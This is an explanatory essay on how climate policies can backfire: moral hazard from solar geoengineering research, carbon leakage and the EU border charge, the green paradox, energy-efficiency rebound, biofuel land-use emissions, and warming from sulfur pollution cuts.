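Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, who support research, offer two historical cases in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021). The first is ocean iron fertilisation, a proposal to add iron to the sea so that algae would grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the deep ocean when they died. Critics warned that even safe field trials would create complacency. Scientists ran more than a dozen trials, which cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers lost interest.

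In this case, research reduced the temptation to rely on a technology, but only because the results were disappointing. Successful trials of stratospheric particles could increase that temptation.

Bodansky and Parker's other case is Britain, where the Royal Society recommended spending £100 million on geoengineering research in 2009. The government later funded three solar geoengineering projects, which ended in 2014. Between the Royal Society's report and 2021, British emissions fell by more than 30% and the country adopted a legally binding net-zero target. Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the research. The programme was also small and produced nothing ready to use, so ministers could hardly have relied on it in place of emissions cuts.

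SRM360 gives two less comforting precedents, adaptation and carbon removal. In the 1990s, people worried that talk of adapting to climate change (by building flood defences, for example) would weaken efforts to prevent it. More recently, the prospect of removing carbon dioxide from the air later has let planners meet long-term targets on paper with smaller cuts now. Opponents of strict cuts have promoted both as alternatives, and SRM360 expects them to do the same with solar geoengineering. It is still unclear how much either has slowed emissions cuts. Both are now established parts of climate policy, and most people would not want to give up flood defences to avoid the risk of weakening emissions cuts.

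### Funding, field trials and bans

In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a five-year solar geoengineering research programme costing $100 million to $200 million. The same year, opposition from Indigenous and environmental groups led Harvard scientists to postpone a balloon flight in Sweden for SCoPEx, an experiment that would have released tiny quantities of particles into the stratosphere. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight. In 2022 some scholars called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering.

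Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments in 2023, after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 outlawed releasing substances into the air to alter the weather or sunlight. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, by contrast, committed about £57 million in 2025 to research that includes small outdoor trials.

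The European Commission asked its scientific advisers for recommendations in August 2023, and SAPEA, a group of European academy networks, reviewed the evidence for them. In December 2024 the advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering, but not on all research.

There is little sign that geoengineering research has changed any country's emissions policy. In 2024 SRM360 saw no clear indication that governments were treating solar geoengineering as a reason to cut less, and Britain kept its net-zero target when it funded the new trials. The US government has promoted coal under Donald Trump, but its case for coal doesn't depend on geoengineering. However, if the prospect of geoengineering had slowed a country's cuts by only 2% or 3%, nobody could reliably separate that from the effects of fuel prices, elections and economic growth.

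## Carbon leakage, the green paradox and rebound in emissions data

Policies that cut emissions in one place can raise them elsewhere, bring them forward in time, or lower the cost of using energy so that people use more of it. These side effects are easier to weigh than the influence of geoengineering research on voters because they are measured in the same unit as the benefit. The sign of a policy's net effect on emissions therefore depends only on whether the side effects are larger than the original cut.

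In *Geoengineering*, Wagner warns against treating all of these effects as moral hazard, which means taking more risk because one feels protected. Most of the effects work through prices, as when a foreign steelmaker wins an order from a taxed European rival.

### Carbon leakage

The leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the area a policy covers, divided by the cut inside it. Suppose a carbon tax lowers a country's emissions by 10 million tonnes. Factories cut 8 million of that by using cleaner methods, and the other 2 million by producing less as they lose business to foreign competitors. If the competitors emit 1.5 times as much for the same goods, they add 3 million tonnes. The country also burns less fuel, which lowers the world price, so buyers elsewhere burn more and add another 1 million. The leakage rate is then 40%, and world emissions fall by 6 million tonnes.

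If the whole cut in emissions had come from lost business, leakage would have been at least 150%. So closing a fairly clean steelworks and importing from a dirty one can raise global emissions, even when the policy that caused the closure does not raise them overall.

The fuel-price channel has a natural limit. When a country uses less oil and the price drops, other buyers use more, but producers also pump less. Let d be the percentage by which other buyers increase their use when the price falls by 1%, and u the percentage by which producers cut output. For a country that is small beside the world market, the share of the saved oil that gets burned anyway is roughly

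$$\frac{d}{d+u}$$

The share of the saving that is lost stays below 100% as long as producers respond to the lower price at all. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, apply the same reasoning to more efficient cars. If the price elasticity of demand (d) is 0.4 and that of supply (u) is 1, about 30% of the saving is lost. If d is 0.6 and u is only 0.2, the loss is about three quarters. They think 20% to 30% is more likely for oil because they expect producers to adjust a good deal in the long run, but they admit that there is little evidence on how much.

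Most economic models of climate policy produce modest leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 modelling studies and found typical rates of 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. Babiker (2005) is a well-known exception and found rates of up to 130%. In his model, large plants have lower costs and customers don't care where a product was made, so a small cost difference can move an entire industry. Real customers do care somewhat, for instance because of delivery times, and a steelworks is expensive to abandon.

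Economists have tested for carbon leakage under the European Union's emissions trading system. Since 2005 it has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and companies must hand in a permit for each tonne they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no shift in trade towards imports in the industries with the highest permit costs. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, found no sign that multinationals had moved emissions from their European sites to their sites elsewhere.

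These results are less reassuring than they look, because permits were cheap during the years studied and governments gave most industrial firms a large share of theirs for free, partly to stop them leaving. Firms therefore had little reason to move. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found some leakage after the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. The carbon embodied in imports from countries without limits to countries with them rose by about 8%.

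Comparisons between firms also can't detect leakage through fuel prices. If lower demand in Europe makes coal slightly cheaper in Asia, the effect won't appear in any European company's accounts. So a leakage rate near zero in the firm data is compatible with the 14% in the models.

The EU is now replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne emitted in making these goods, at a price tied to that of EU permits, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Those who bring in less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year are exempt. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in 2027, and the EU will phase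 out free permits for these industries by 2034.

In the models that Branger and Quirion pooled, charges of this kind lowered average leakage from 14% to 6%. The European scheme may reduce it less, because it protects European producers in their home market but not when they export. Foreign producers could also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without changing how they make it. The scheme also doesn't address leakage through cheaper fuel. Importers haven't yet paid for a full year, so nobody will be able to measure the effect for some time.

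### The green paradox

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policy could raise emissions. Owners of fossil fuels who expect tight restrictions in 20 years will want to sell before then. The extra supply lowers today's price, so people burn more.

In a simple example, many competing owners hold 100 barrels of oil between them and can sell it in two periods. In each period the price is $120 minus $1 for every barrel sold, and extraction costs $50 a barrel. If we ignore interest, the owners sell 50 barrels in each period at $70. The government then announces a limit of 20 barrels for the second period. The owners respond by selling 70 barrels in the first period, at which point the price has fallen to the extraction cost, and the last 10 barrels stay in the ground.

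The policy cuts later sales by 30 barrels and raises current sales by 20, which offsets 67% of the cut. If extraction were free, the owners would sell 80 barrels now, and the offset would be 100%.

Economists call it a weak green paradox when early emissions rise, and a strong one when total damage rises. Early emissions rise in both versions of the example. With $50 extraction costs, total damage rises only if a barrel burned now does more than 1.5 times as much harm as one burned later. With free extraction, the same fuel is burned sooner, so total damage rises if earlier warming is at all worse. Whether the paradox is strong therefore depends largely on how much fuel is so cheap to extract that its owners would sell it at almost any price. Much Middle Eastern oil is that cheap, but a good deal of coal costs too much to mine to be sold at a very low price.

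The first real test of the green paradox used a policy aimed at sulphur dioxide. In 1990 the US Congress passed the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power stations from 1995. Mine owners therefore had several years' notice, and those with high-sulphur coal had the most to lose. In *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) found that coal prices fell during those years, as Sinn's argument predicts. They found some indication that power stations burned more coal, but none that they burned more high-sulphur coal. Di Maria and colleagues thought that market conditions and other regulations had stopped the lower prices from raising emissions.

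The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate the next year. In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) compared the bill's daily odds in a prediction market with the price of oil futures, which are contracts to deliver oil at a set date. When the bill looked more likely to pass, oil futures fell. In a revised version of the paper, Norman and Schlenker report that contracts for distant dates fell the most.

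Near-term oil prices fell too, as the green paradox requires, since lower prices today lead people to burn more today. A fall in distant prices alone might only have meant that traders expected weaker demand later. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2% to 4%. They found similar price falls after two court rulings that pointed to tighter limits on fossil fuels and, across four decades, when the news media paid more attention to climate policy.

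This is good evidence for the weak version, although nobody could observe the extra consumption because the bill never became law. It is much weaker evidence for the strong version. Burning oil released about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the time, so a rise of 2% to 4% would have added roughly 200 to 450 million tonnes a year. The bill was meant to cut American emissions by about 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050. Total damage would have risen only if the early increase had lasted for decades or foreigners had burned most of the fuel that Americans gave up. Neither the coal study nor the oil study measured total damage, so the strong paradox remains a theoretical possibility.

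The paradox also concerns when a restriction starts more than whether to impose one, because owners have no time to sell ahead of a restriction that starts immediately.

### Rebound in homes and cars

Rebound is the extra energy use that follows when an efficiency gain makes something cheaper to run. Economists state it as a percentage of the expected saving, calculated in the same way as risk compensation. If a new car needs 20% less fuel per kilometre, its owner would have to drive 25% further to burn as much as before. Jevons (1865) argued that responses this large happened in industry, and that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Economists still call backfire in energy use the Jevons paradox.

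Direct rebound is extra use of the improved product. Researchers usually estimate it from how people react to fuel prices, assuming a driver treats a 10% cut in fuel per kilometre like a 10% cut in the price of petrol. Based on the more rigorous studies in rich countries, Gillingham and colleagues put direct rebound at 5% to 40%, with most estimates below 25%. Estimates for poorer countries fall in a similar range but come from worse data. None of those they list reaches 100%, and the highest is 62%, for petrol in Lebanon.

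The assumption behind these figures could be wrong in either direction. Drivers might respond less to efficiency than to the petrol price, because they see the price every time they fill up and may hardly notice their car's efficiency. They might also respond more to efficiency, because it lasts. Studies have found both weaker and stronger responses to efficiency.

Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on other things. A family that saves on petrol might buy books or a flight. Most recent studies estimate indirect rebound at 5% to 15%. Gillingham and colleagues estimate the total rebound from consumer behaviour at 20% to 40%.

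### Mexico's new air conditioners

From 2009 to 2012 the Mexican government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) measured the effect in *Cash for Coolers*, using the electricity bills of every residential customer in the country. Households that replaced a refrigerator used 8% less electricity, about a quarter of what analysts had predicted they would save. Households that replaced an air conditioner used more than before.

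In the working paper, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012) compared each household's bills before and after the replacement with those of a nearby household, often next door, that hadn't taken part. A new air conditioner raised electricity use by about 80 kilowatt hours (kWh) a year, nearly all of it in summer. A World Bank study had predicted a saving of 1,200 kWh.

The offset is about 107% when measured against that forecast, but the forecast was far too optimistic. New room air conditioners were only about 13% more efficient than those sold ten years earlier, which would save a typical household about 100 kWh a year if its habits didn't change. The offset is 180% when measured against that saving.

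Either way the figure exceeds 100%, but rebound probably explains only part of it. For rebound to explain all of it, households would have had to run their air conditioners 26% more, a much stronger response than earlier research had found. Davis and colleagues suspect that some of the old machines were broken or barely working, although the rules required them to work. Some of the new ones were probably larger. They were also quieter and came with remote controls, which makes people more willing to leave them on.

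Novan and Smith (2016), in *The Incentive to Overinvest in Energy Efficiency*, used hourly smart-meter data and found that households that upgraded their air conditioners cut their electricity use by 5%. This result may not apply to other places, because a family that has been putting up with the heat to save money has more reason to run a more efficient air conditioner for longer than one that already keeps its home cool.

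The Mexican programme did not backfire as a whole either, because about nine in ten replacements were refrigerators. Over its first two years, the refrigerators saved about 112 million kWh annually, and the air conditioners offset 7% of that by adding about 8 million. The cost was a bigger problem. Davis and colleagues estimated that the programme spent roughly $500 in subsidies for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, while they valued avoiding a ton at $20.

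Rebound also has a benefit that leakage lacks. The families who used more electricity got cooler rooms. Gillingham and colleagues argue that rebound is usually a gain for society unless the extra energy is very polluting, and that policies designed to suppress it are likely to do more harm than good. A policy can therefore benefit people overall even when rebound offsets more than 100% of the expected electricity savings, but it fails if its purpose was to cut emissions.

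### Rebound across whole economies

Household studies leave out what happens when millions of people and firms become more efficient at once. Fuel prices fall, as they do with leakage. Energy-intensive industries become more profitable and grow, and the money saved can speed up economic growth. Most claims of backfire depend on this faster economic growth.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 estimates of these effects. Twenty-one came from models of an economy run with and without an improvement in energy efficiency, and their average rebound was 58%. The other 12 used a mixture of methods, many based on historical data, and averaged 71%.

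Three of those 12 put rebound above 100%, at least for some countries. Among the 21 models, only one, of Scotland, did so for an efficiency improvement across all industries, at just over 130%. A similar model of the whole United Kingdom gave about 30%. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when it can generate power more cheaply, it generates more for export. Part of the Scottish backfire comes from counting only Scotland's energy use, since the English and Welsh buyers may be burning less fuel of their own. Two other models produced backfire for improvements in particular industries, such as metals.

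The estimates are so uncertain because nobody can observe the same economy with and without the efficiency gain. Energy use and efficiency have both risen for more than a century, along with incomes, population and the number of things that run on electricity. Gillingham and colleagues doubt that anyone can use historical data to separate the effect of efficiency from the rest. Some results are plainly wrong, such as those of one study in Brockway and colleagues' review, which put rebound at 636% in Indonesia and minus 2,716% in Brazil.

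Models avoid that problem by assuming how easily firms can use energy in place of workers and machines. Rebound is low if they can't do so at all, because cheaper energy then gives them no reason to use more of it per unit of output, but it may exceed 100% if they can do so easily. Measurements of this flexibility contradict each other. Other assumptions matter too. In the British model, rebound for electricity was 21% if the number of people willing to work was fixed, and 47% if higher wages drew more people into jobs. When researchers varied their assumptions, rebound in the 21 models ranged from around zero to more than 200%.

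Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to two studies. One simulated the efficiency policies that the International Energy Agency expected governments to adopt, and estimated a worldwide rebound of about 50% by 2030. The other identified unexpected changes in efficiency in US data from 1973 to 2016 and tracked energy use afterwards, a method that requires fewer assumptions about how the economy works. It found a rebound of about 100% after four years. Some of the same researchers later applied the method to four European countries in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?* (Berner, Bruns and colleagues, 2022), and found rebounds of 78% to 101% after two years. If these estimates are right, efficiency improvements alone save little or no energy.

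Gillingham and colleagues had reached a lower figure. Their subjective assessment was that they would not expect total rebound to exceed 60% in most cases, with about 30% from consumers, 25% from lower fuel prices and 5% from growth. This is close to the averages that Brockway and colleagues later found, although Gillingham's review treats rebound as overplayed and Brockway's treats it as neglected. The main disagreement is over whether growth adds 5% or 50%, and the evidence on that has not improved much. Stern (2020) recalls that Sorrell, reviewing the question in 2009, could not tell whether backfire was common. Better methods since then have moved the central estimates up towards 100% but have not shown that the true figure is above it.

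Efficiency measures can also change energy use and emissions in opposite directions. In one Scandinavian model that Brockway and colleagues cite, more efficient homes lowered total energy use, despite a rebound of about 40%, but raised carbon emissions. The homes already ran on nearly carbon-free electricity, so using less of it prevented few emissions, and the families spent the money they saved on goods that took more fossil fuel to make.

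A government worried about rebound can put a binding cap on emissions alongside its efficiency rules. People may still use more energy when it gets cheaper, but under the cap this raises the price of permits instead of total emissions.

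## Computer models and measurements of biofuel mandates and sulfur cuts

Leakage and rebound usually cancel only part of a climate policy's benefit. The effect of biofuel mandates, which require companies to blend fuel from crops into petrol and diesel, is less certain. Nearly twenty years after researchers first challenged the American mandate, they still disagree about whether it has cut emissions at all. Limits on sulfur in fuel save lives by cleaning the air but also let the planet warm. For both policies, researchers can measure only part of the chain from cause to effect and must model the rest.

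### From a mandate to cleared land

Analysts calculate that corn ethanol emits about 20% less carbon dioxide than petrol, but only because they subtract the carbon dioxide that the corn took from the air as it grew. Burning either fuel releases just over 70 grams per megajoule of energy (a litre of petrol holds about 32 megajoules). Growing corn and turning it into ethanol emits another 64 grams, against 19 for producing petrol. Subtracting the 62 grams that the corn absorbed leaves a total of 74 grams for ethanol, compared with 92 for petrol.

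But the corn might have grown anyway. If a farmer sells an ethanol plant the corn that would have fed pigs, the field absorbs no more carbon than before. The pigs still need feed, so the price of corn rises and farmers elsewhere plant more. Some of their new fields replace forest or grassland, and clearing that land releases carbon from the plants and soil. Economists call this indirect land-use change, because the clearing can happen a continent away from the cornfield.

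*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) traced this chain with a model of world farming. The model simulated an extra 56 billion litres of American ethanol a year, which would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares. In the simulation, corn prices rose by 40%, soybean prices by 20% and wheat prices by 17%, and American corn exports fell by 62%. Distillers' grains, a by-product of ethanol that animals can eat, replaced about a third of the lost feed, and people ate slightly less meat. Farmers around the world made up most of the remainder by cultivating 10.8 million more hectares, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.3 million in China and India.

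### The payback period

Clearing land releases most of its carbon quickly, while ethanol saves a little each year. The payback period is the time it takes for the savings to equal the initial release. In the simulation, each cleared hectare released 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average, and each hectare of corn for ethanol saved 1.8 tonnes a year. So

$$P = \frac{\text{carbon released}}{\text{yearly saving}} = \frac{10.8 \times 351}{12.8 \times 1.8} \approx 165 \text{ years}$$

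Searchinger and colleagues give 167 years, and the small difference comes from rounding. Over a period of T years, the offset is P/T, which is about 5.6 over 30 years and 1.7 over a century. It drops below 1 only after 167 years. A longer time horizon therefore favours ethanol, but only if cars still burn it in the 2180s and would otherwise burn petrol.

The result depends heavily on which land farmers clear. In these estimates, clearing forest releases 604 to 1,146 tonnes a hectare, and clearing grassland or savannah releases 75 to 305. If farmers cleared only the grassland that holds the least carbon, the biofuel would take 35 years to offset the carbon released. If they cleared only the forest that holds the least carbon, it would take about 280 years. Brazilian sugarcane could offset its carbon in 4 years if it replaced only pasture, but in 45 if the displaced ranchers cleared rainforest.

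Searchinger and colleagues also tried assumptions that favoured corn ethanol. They assumed that higher yields would supply a fifth of the replacement grain, that clearing land would release half as much carbon, and that ethanol would cut emissions by 40% instead of 20%, before counting land use. Ethanol then took 34 years to offset the carbon released by clearing, so it still raised total emissions slightly over the first 30 years.

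### Why later models gave lower estimates

Most of the lower estimates come from GTAP, Purdue University's model of the world economy. *Indirect Land-Use Change*, a review by the American research institute Resources for the Future, tracks GTAP's results over time. In 2010, Hertel and colleagues used the model to estimate land-use emissions of 27 grams per megajoule for corn ethanol, compared with 104 in the 2008 simulation. By 2017, after several revisions to GTAP, the figure was 12. Ethanol saves 18 grams in the 2008 accounts, so these estimates imply offsets of 5.8 for the 2008 simulation, 1.5 for 2010 and 0.7 for 2017. The revisions to GTAP alone were enough to move the offset from above 1 to below 1, which changes the sign.

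When crop prices rise, people eat less, farmers get more out of existing land, and farmers clear new land. Only the clearing releases much carbon, so modellers who assume the other two responses are large get a low emissions estimate. If half of the diverted food is never replaced, the 2008 estimate falls from 104 grams to about 52. If farmers also supply 80% of the extra planting by growing crops more often on existing fields, it falls to about 10.

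Both assumptions have appeared in GTAP, though in different versions. Berry, Searchinger and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Economic Basis for GTAP*, object that no economic study supports the 80% figure. They point out that American farmers have recently grown two crops a year on about 40% less land than in 2007 to 2011. They admit that this trend doesn't show how farmers respond to prices, since other things changed too, but the modellers had relied on the same kind of evidence. GTAP also can't represent the conversion of forest that nobody manages for timber, which includes much of the world's carbon-rich land.

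The effect of prices on yields is just as contentious. Searchinger's team assumed that higher prices would leave average yields unchanged, because farmers would use more fertiliser but also plant poorer land. GTAP's modellers assumed that a 1% rise in price raises yields by 0.25%, so a 40% rise would add 10%. Steven Berry, a Yale economist, thinks the data support an effect near zero. Resources for the Future notes that the newer studies measure short-run responses, and that farmers can usually adjust more over a longer period. That objection is fair, but farmers would also have more time to build roads into forests.

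Berry and colleagues offer a benchmark of 200 grams per megajoule, the average carbon lost worldwide in creating the cropland to grow enough corn for a megajoule of fuel. It is a useful check on very low figures, but it describes past clearing, and the next hectare cleared could hold much more or much less carbon. It is also not independent support for the 2008 paper, because Searchinger co-wrote both papers.

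Biofuels can also look better for the climate in an estimate because people eat less. In the 2008 simulation, about half of the fall in meat and dairy consumption reflected poorer diets in developing countries. A climate estimate that counts this as an emissions saving leaves out the harm to people's health.

In June 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a comparison of five models it had run on the same scenarios. The results varied widely, and one model, ADAGE, estimated corn ethanol's land-use emissions at slightly below zero. More runs of the same models can't resolve these differences, because the modellers disagree about how farmers and other people behave.

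### Measuring the American mandate

Congress created the US Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, estimated the expansion's effects between 2008 and 2016. They used past prices to estimate how much the extra demand for ethanol had raised the price of corn, then used land surveys to estimate how farmers respond to prices. They still needed a model of soil carbon to estimate emissions from the converted land.

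"Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard" attributes 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year, a 31% rise in corn prices and 2.1 million hectares of additional cropland to the expansion of the mandate. Most of that land came from pasture or from the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to leave fields under grass for 10 to 15 years. Converting it, and continuing to farm other fields that would have been retired, left about 398 million tonnes more carbon dioxide in the air. Spread over 30 years of ethanol, that is 29.7 grams per megajoule. Nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser adds the equivalent of 9 grams, for a total of 38.7. In 2010, EPA had predicted that land-use change inside the United States would save 3.8 grams per megajoule.

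The interval for the corn price estimate is wide, from 5% to 70%. The interval for cropland is much narrower, from 1.8 to 2.5 million hectares, which suggests that it leaves out most of the uncertainty about prices.

Lark and colleagues then put their domestic figure into three existing accounts of ethanol's emissions: EPA's 2010 analysis, California's fuel standard, and GREET, a model from Argonne National Laboratory. The table breaks down the results in grams per megajoule, with the first two columns and the offsets calculated from their totals.

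| Account | Saving before land use | Land-use emissions abroad | Offset with 38.7 g at home | Ethanol compared with petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2010 | 46 | 30 | 1.49 | +24% |
| California | 42 | 15 | 1.28 | +12.5% |
| GREET | 47 | 5 | 0.94 | −3% |

At 38.7 grams, domestic land use cancels between 83% and 92% of the saving. Whether the offset exceeds 1 depends on emissions abroad, which Lark and colleagues took from the older models instead of measuring. They are right that leaving out foreign land would make ethanol look too good. But their strongest claim, that ethanol is probably at least 24% worse than petrol, depends partly on the kind of simulation their study was meant to improve on. In the commentary *The sobering truth about corn ethanol*, Hill took the study to show that the mandate had raised emissions. Under GREET's accounting, the study shows that the mandate had almost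 no effect on them.

### The objections and the reply

Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues, several of whom work on GTAP or GREET, argued in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* (2022) that the estimated emissions were too high. They examined aerial images of converted fields in one Nebraska county and one Iowa county, and found that many had been idle for less than ten years. Such land stores less carbon than old grassland, so they thought the soil model could exaggerate the loss by a factor of two to eight. They also argued that the 9 grams for fertiliser were already in the existing accounts, and that changes in oil prices and a ban on another petrol additive had raised demand for ethanol.

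In *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022), Lark's team answered that the images were irrelevant because the amount and type of converted land came from a government survey. They also said that EPA's analysis counts fertiliser on newly converted land separately, so substituting their own figure didn't cause double counting. This is convincing for EPA's analysis but doesn't address GREET, which according to Taheripour and colleagues uses actual fertiliser data up to 2018. Without the 9 grams, ethanol in the GREET analysis would be about 13% better than petrol instead of 3%.

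The reply also said that the 2005 version of the mandate already covered the ethanol needed to replace the banned additive, and that the estimates describe the effect of extra ethanol demand whatever its cause. For someone deciding whether to expand ethanol production, the effect per gallon matters more than how much of the extra demand the law caused.

The argument about soil is harder to settle. In 2019, members of Lark's team warned that the soil model might overestimate losses on previously ploughed land. They withdrew the warning in the reply because they found on closer reading that many of the grasslands the model was based on had been farmed, some as recently as four years before researchers studied them.

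The US Department of Agriculture raised a stronger objection eight months later. Its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) argues that a field returning to crops can't lose more carbon than it gained while under grass. Lark and colleagues' figures imply a loss of 72.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre. To store that much in 15 years, an acre would have had to gain 4.85 tonnes a year, about twelve times the 0.4 tonnes that the department uses for such land. Over 30 years, it would still have had to gain 2.4 tonnes a year.

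USDA's figure also comes from a model. Lark's team complained that nobody had properly tested the soil figures in rival ethanol studies, including those from a predecessor of USDA's model, against field measurements. The team cites cases in which ploughing retired farmland released about as much carbon as ploughing natural grassland. Both sides agree that such measurements are scarce, and USDA has begun sampling soil on retired fields. But a twelvefold gap is large, and Lark and colleagues' soil estimate is probably too high for land that was under grass for only one contract.

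A moderate error is enough to change the sign of the result. In EPA's account, halving the loss of carbon from land lowers the offset from 1.49 to 1.17, and also removing the 9 grams for fertiliser lowers it to 0.97. The sign of corn ethanol's effect is therefore uncertain even within a single greenhouse gas account, with one intended benefit and a 30-year horizon.

The evidence is more damaging for diesel made from vegetable oil. Chen and colleagues (2025), as reported by Resources for the Future, estimated that demand for biofuel caused about a fifth of the conversion of forest to oil palm in Indonesia and Malaysia between 2002 and 2018. They concluded that diesel from vegetable oil had produced more carbon per megajoule than fossil diesel. Buyers can replace one vegetable oil with another, so burning American soybean oil as fuel can lead to new palm plantations in Borneo.

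### Biofuel rules up to 2026

Governments have used the same uncertain estimates in very different ways. Under the Renewable Fuel Standard, EPA counts indirect land-use change when it first approves a type of fuel, and corn ethanol must normally emit at least 20% less greenhouse gas than gasoline to qualify. EPA hasn't routinely updated the estimates since. California includes them in each fuel's carbon score, which affects what the fuel is worth to its producer.

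The European Union decided that the estimates were too uncertain for a carbon score, so it limited quantities instead. Fuels from food and feed crops can count for at most 7% of a member country's transport energy under the EU's renewable energy targets, or one percentage point above the country's 2020 share if that is lower. Countries must stop counting palm oil fuels by 2030 unless producers can certify a low risk of land-use change. Crop-based fuels don't count towards the EU's separate requirements for cleaner aviation fuel, which began to apply in 2025.

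The United States has moved the other way on subsidies. Since 2025, a federal tax credit called 45Z has paid fuel producers more the further their fuel's emissions fall below a set level. In July 2025, Congress extended the credit to 2029 and told the Treasury to leave emissions from indirect land-use change out of the calculation, starting with fuel produced in 2026. A producer of soybean diesel can therefore earn more for the same fuel. Resources for the Future says there is broad agreement that indirect land-use change occurs, so counting its emissions as zero is almost certainly wrong, even if the true figure is uncertain.

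International aviation's offsetting scheme combines estimates from two models in a way that also favours lower figures. If the estimates are within 8.9 grams of each other, the scheme averages them. If they are further apart, it takes the lower one and adds a small penalty. This is odd, because a wider disagreement between the models can give a fuel a better score.

California reopened the question at a workshop in November 2025. In *Biofuels and Land Use*, Berry (2025) told regulators there that biofuel mandates cause tropical deforestation and urged them to greatly reduce the required volumes, or at least stop raising them.

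### How sulfur hides warming

Coal and heavy fuel oil contain sulfur, which forms sulfur dioxide when it burns. In the air, the gas turns into tiny sulfate particles within days. People who breathe them in are more likely to develop heart and lung disease. The particles also reflect sunlight, directly and by brightening clouds.

Water vapour condenses on the particles, so a polluted cloud has more, smaller droplets. If the same amount of water forms eight times as many droplets, each is half as wide and their total surface area doubles. The cloud then reflects more sunlight and looks whiter. Ships that burned dirty fuel in clean ocean air used to leave bright streaks in the clouds, known as ship tracks.

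Rain washes sulfate out of the lower atmosphere within a week or two, while much of the carbon dioxide from the same fuel stays for centuries. The cooling therefore ends soon after the pollution stops, and the greenhouse gases already in the air then produce the warming that the particles had prevented. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that human influences other than greenhouse gases, mainly such particles, had cooled the planet by 0 to 0.8°C.

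### Estimates for ships and East Asia

On 1 January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulfur in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Sulfur emissions from ships fell by about 80%, and satellites recorded fewer ship tracks. The total effect on clouds is much harder to measure, because weather changes clouds far more than ships do and many of the affected clouds have no visible track.

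Scientists express the effect as radiative forcing, the extra energy the planet absorbs, in watts per square metre. By the IPCC's central figures, each watt leads to roughly 0.45°C of warming over a few decades. Gettelman and colleagues (2024) used model simulations to estimate a forcing of 0.12 watts from the shipping rule, which would mean about 0.05°C of warming. Yuan and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.2 watts averaged over the oceans, which is about 0.14 watts over the whole globe, or 0.06°C. They suggested that the rule could double the rate of warming in the 2020s, but this seems too high, since doubling it would take about 0.2°C of extra warming in a decade.

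Hansen and colleagues (2025) estimated a much larger forcing of 0.5 watts, which implies about 0.2°C of warming. They based this on satellite data showing that the planet has been absorbing more sunlight, particularly over oceans with heavy ship traffic. But warmer seas can also thin low clouds, and China was reducing its air pollution upwind of the North Pacific in the same years, so the shipping rule probably explains only part of the change. Watson-Parris and colleagues (2025) found that the rule's effect on temperature was within the planet's natural variation.

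China's clean-up had a comparable effect. Samset and colleagues (2025) ran eight climate models with a 75% cut in East Asian sulfate pollution, close to what China had achieved since about 2010. In the simulations, the planet warmed by 0.07°C, give or take 0.05°C. They think the clean-up is a main reason global warming has sped up since 2010. The simulated pattern, with strong warming in the North Pacific, broadly matches measurements. This gives their explanation some support, though other causes could produce a similar pattern.

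The estimates for ships differ by a factor of four, but all of them show warming. Errors of that size matter more for ethanol, where a twofold error in soil carbon can help turn a climate benefit into a loss, so ethanol may not provide the benefit its supporters value it for. Sulfur limits do make the air cleaner, but it is unclear how much warming that is worth.

### Deaths now and warming later

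Sofiev and colleagues (2018) estimated that the shipping rule would prevent about 137,000 early deaths a year, roughly a third of those that ship pollution caused. Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that China had about 400,000 fewer deaths in 2017 than it would have had with air pollution at its 2013 level, counting the effects of all fine particles, not just sulfate. Both teams combined simulated pollution levels with death rates from studies of people exposed to different amounts of pollution, so the numbers are uncertain, but hardly anyone doubts that the clean-up saved lives.

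If the shipping rule adds 0.05°C of warming, a full degree would have to kill more than about 2.7 million people a year for the rule to kill more people each year than it saves. With Hansen's 0.2°C, the threshold is about 700,000. WHO has projected that climate change as a whole will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernutrition. By that estimate, the rule saves far more people than it kills, even with Hansen's figure, but the estimate leaves out floods, wars and everything after 2050.

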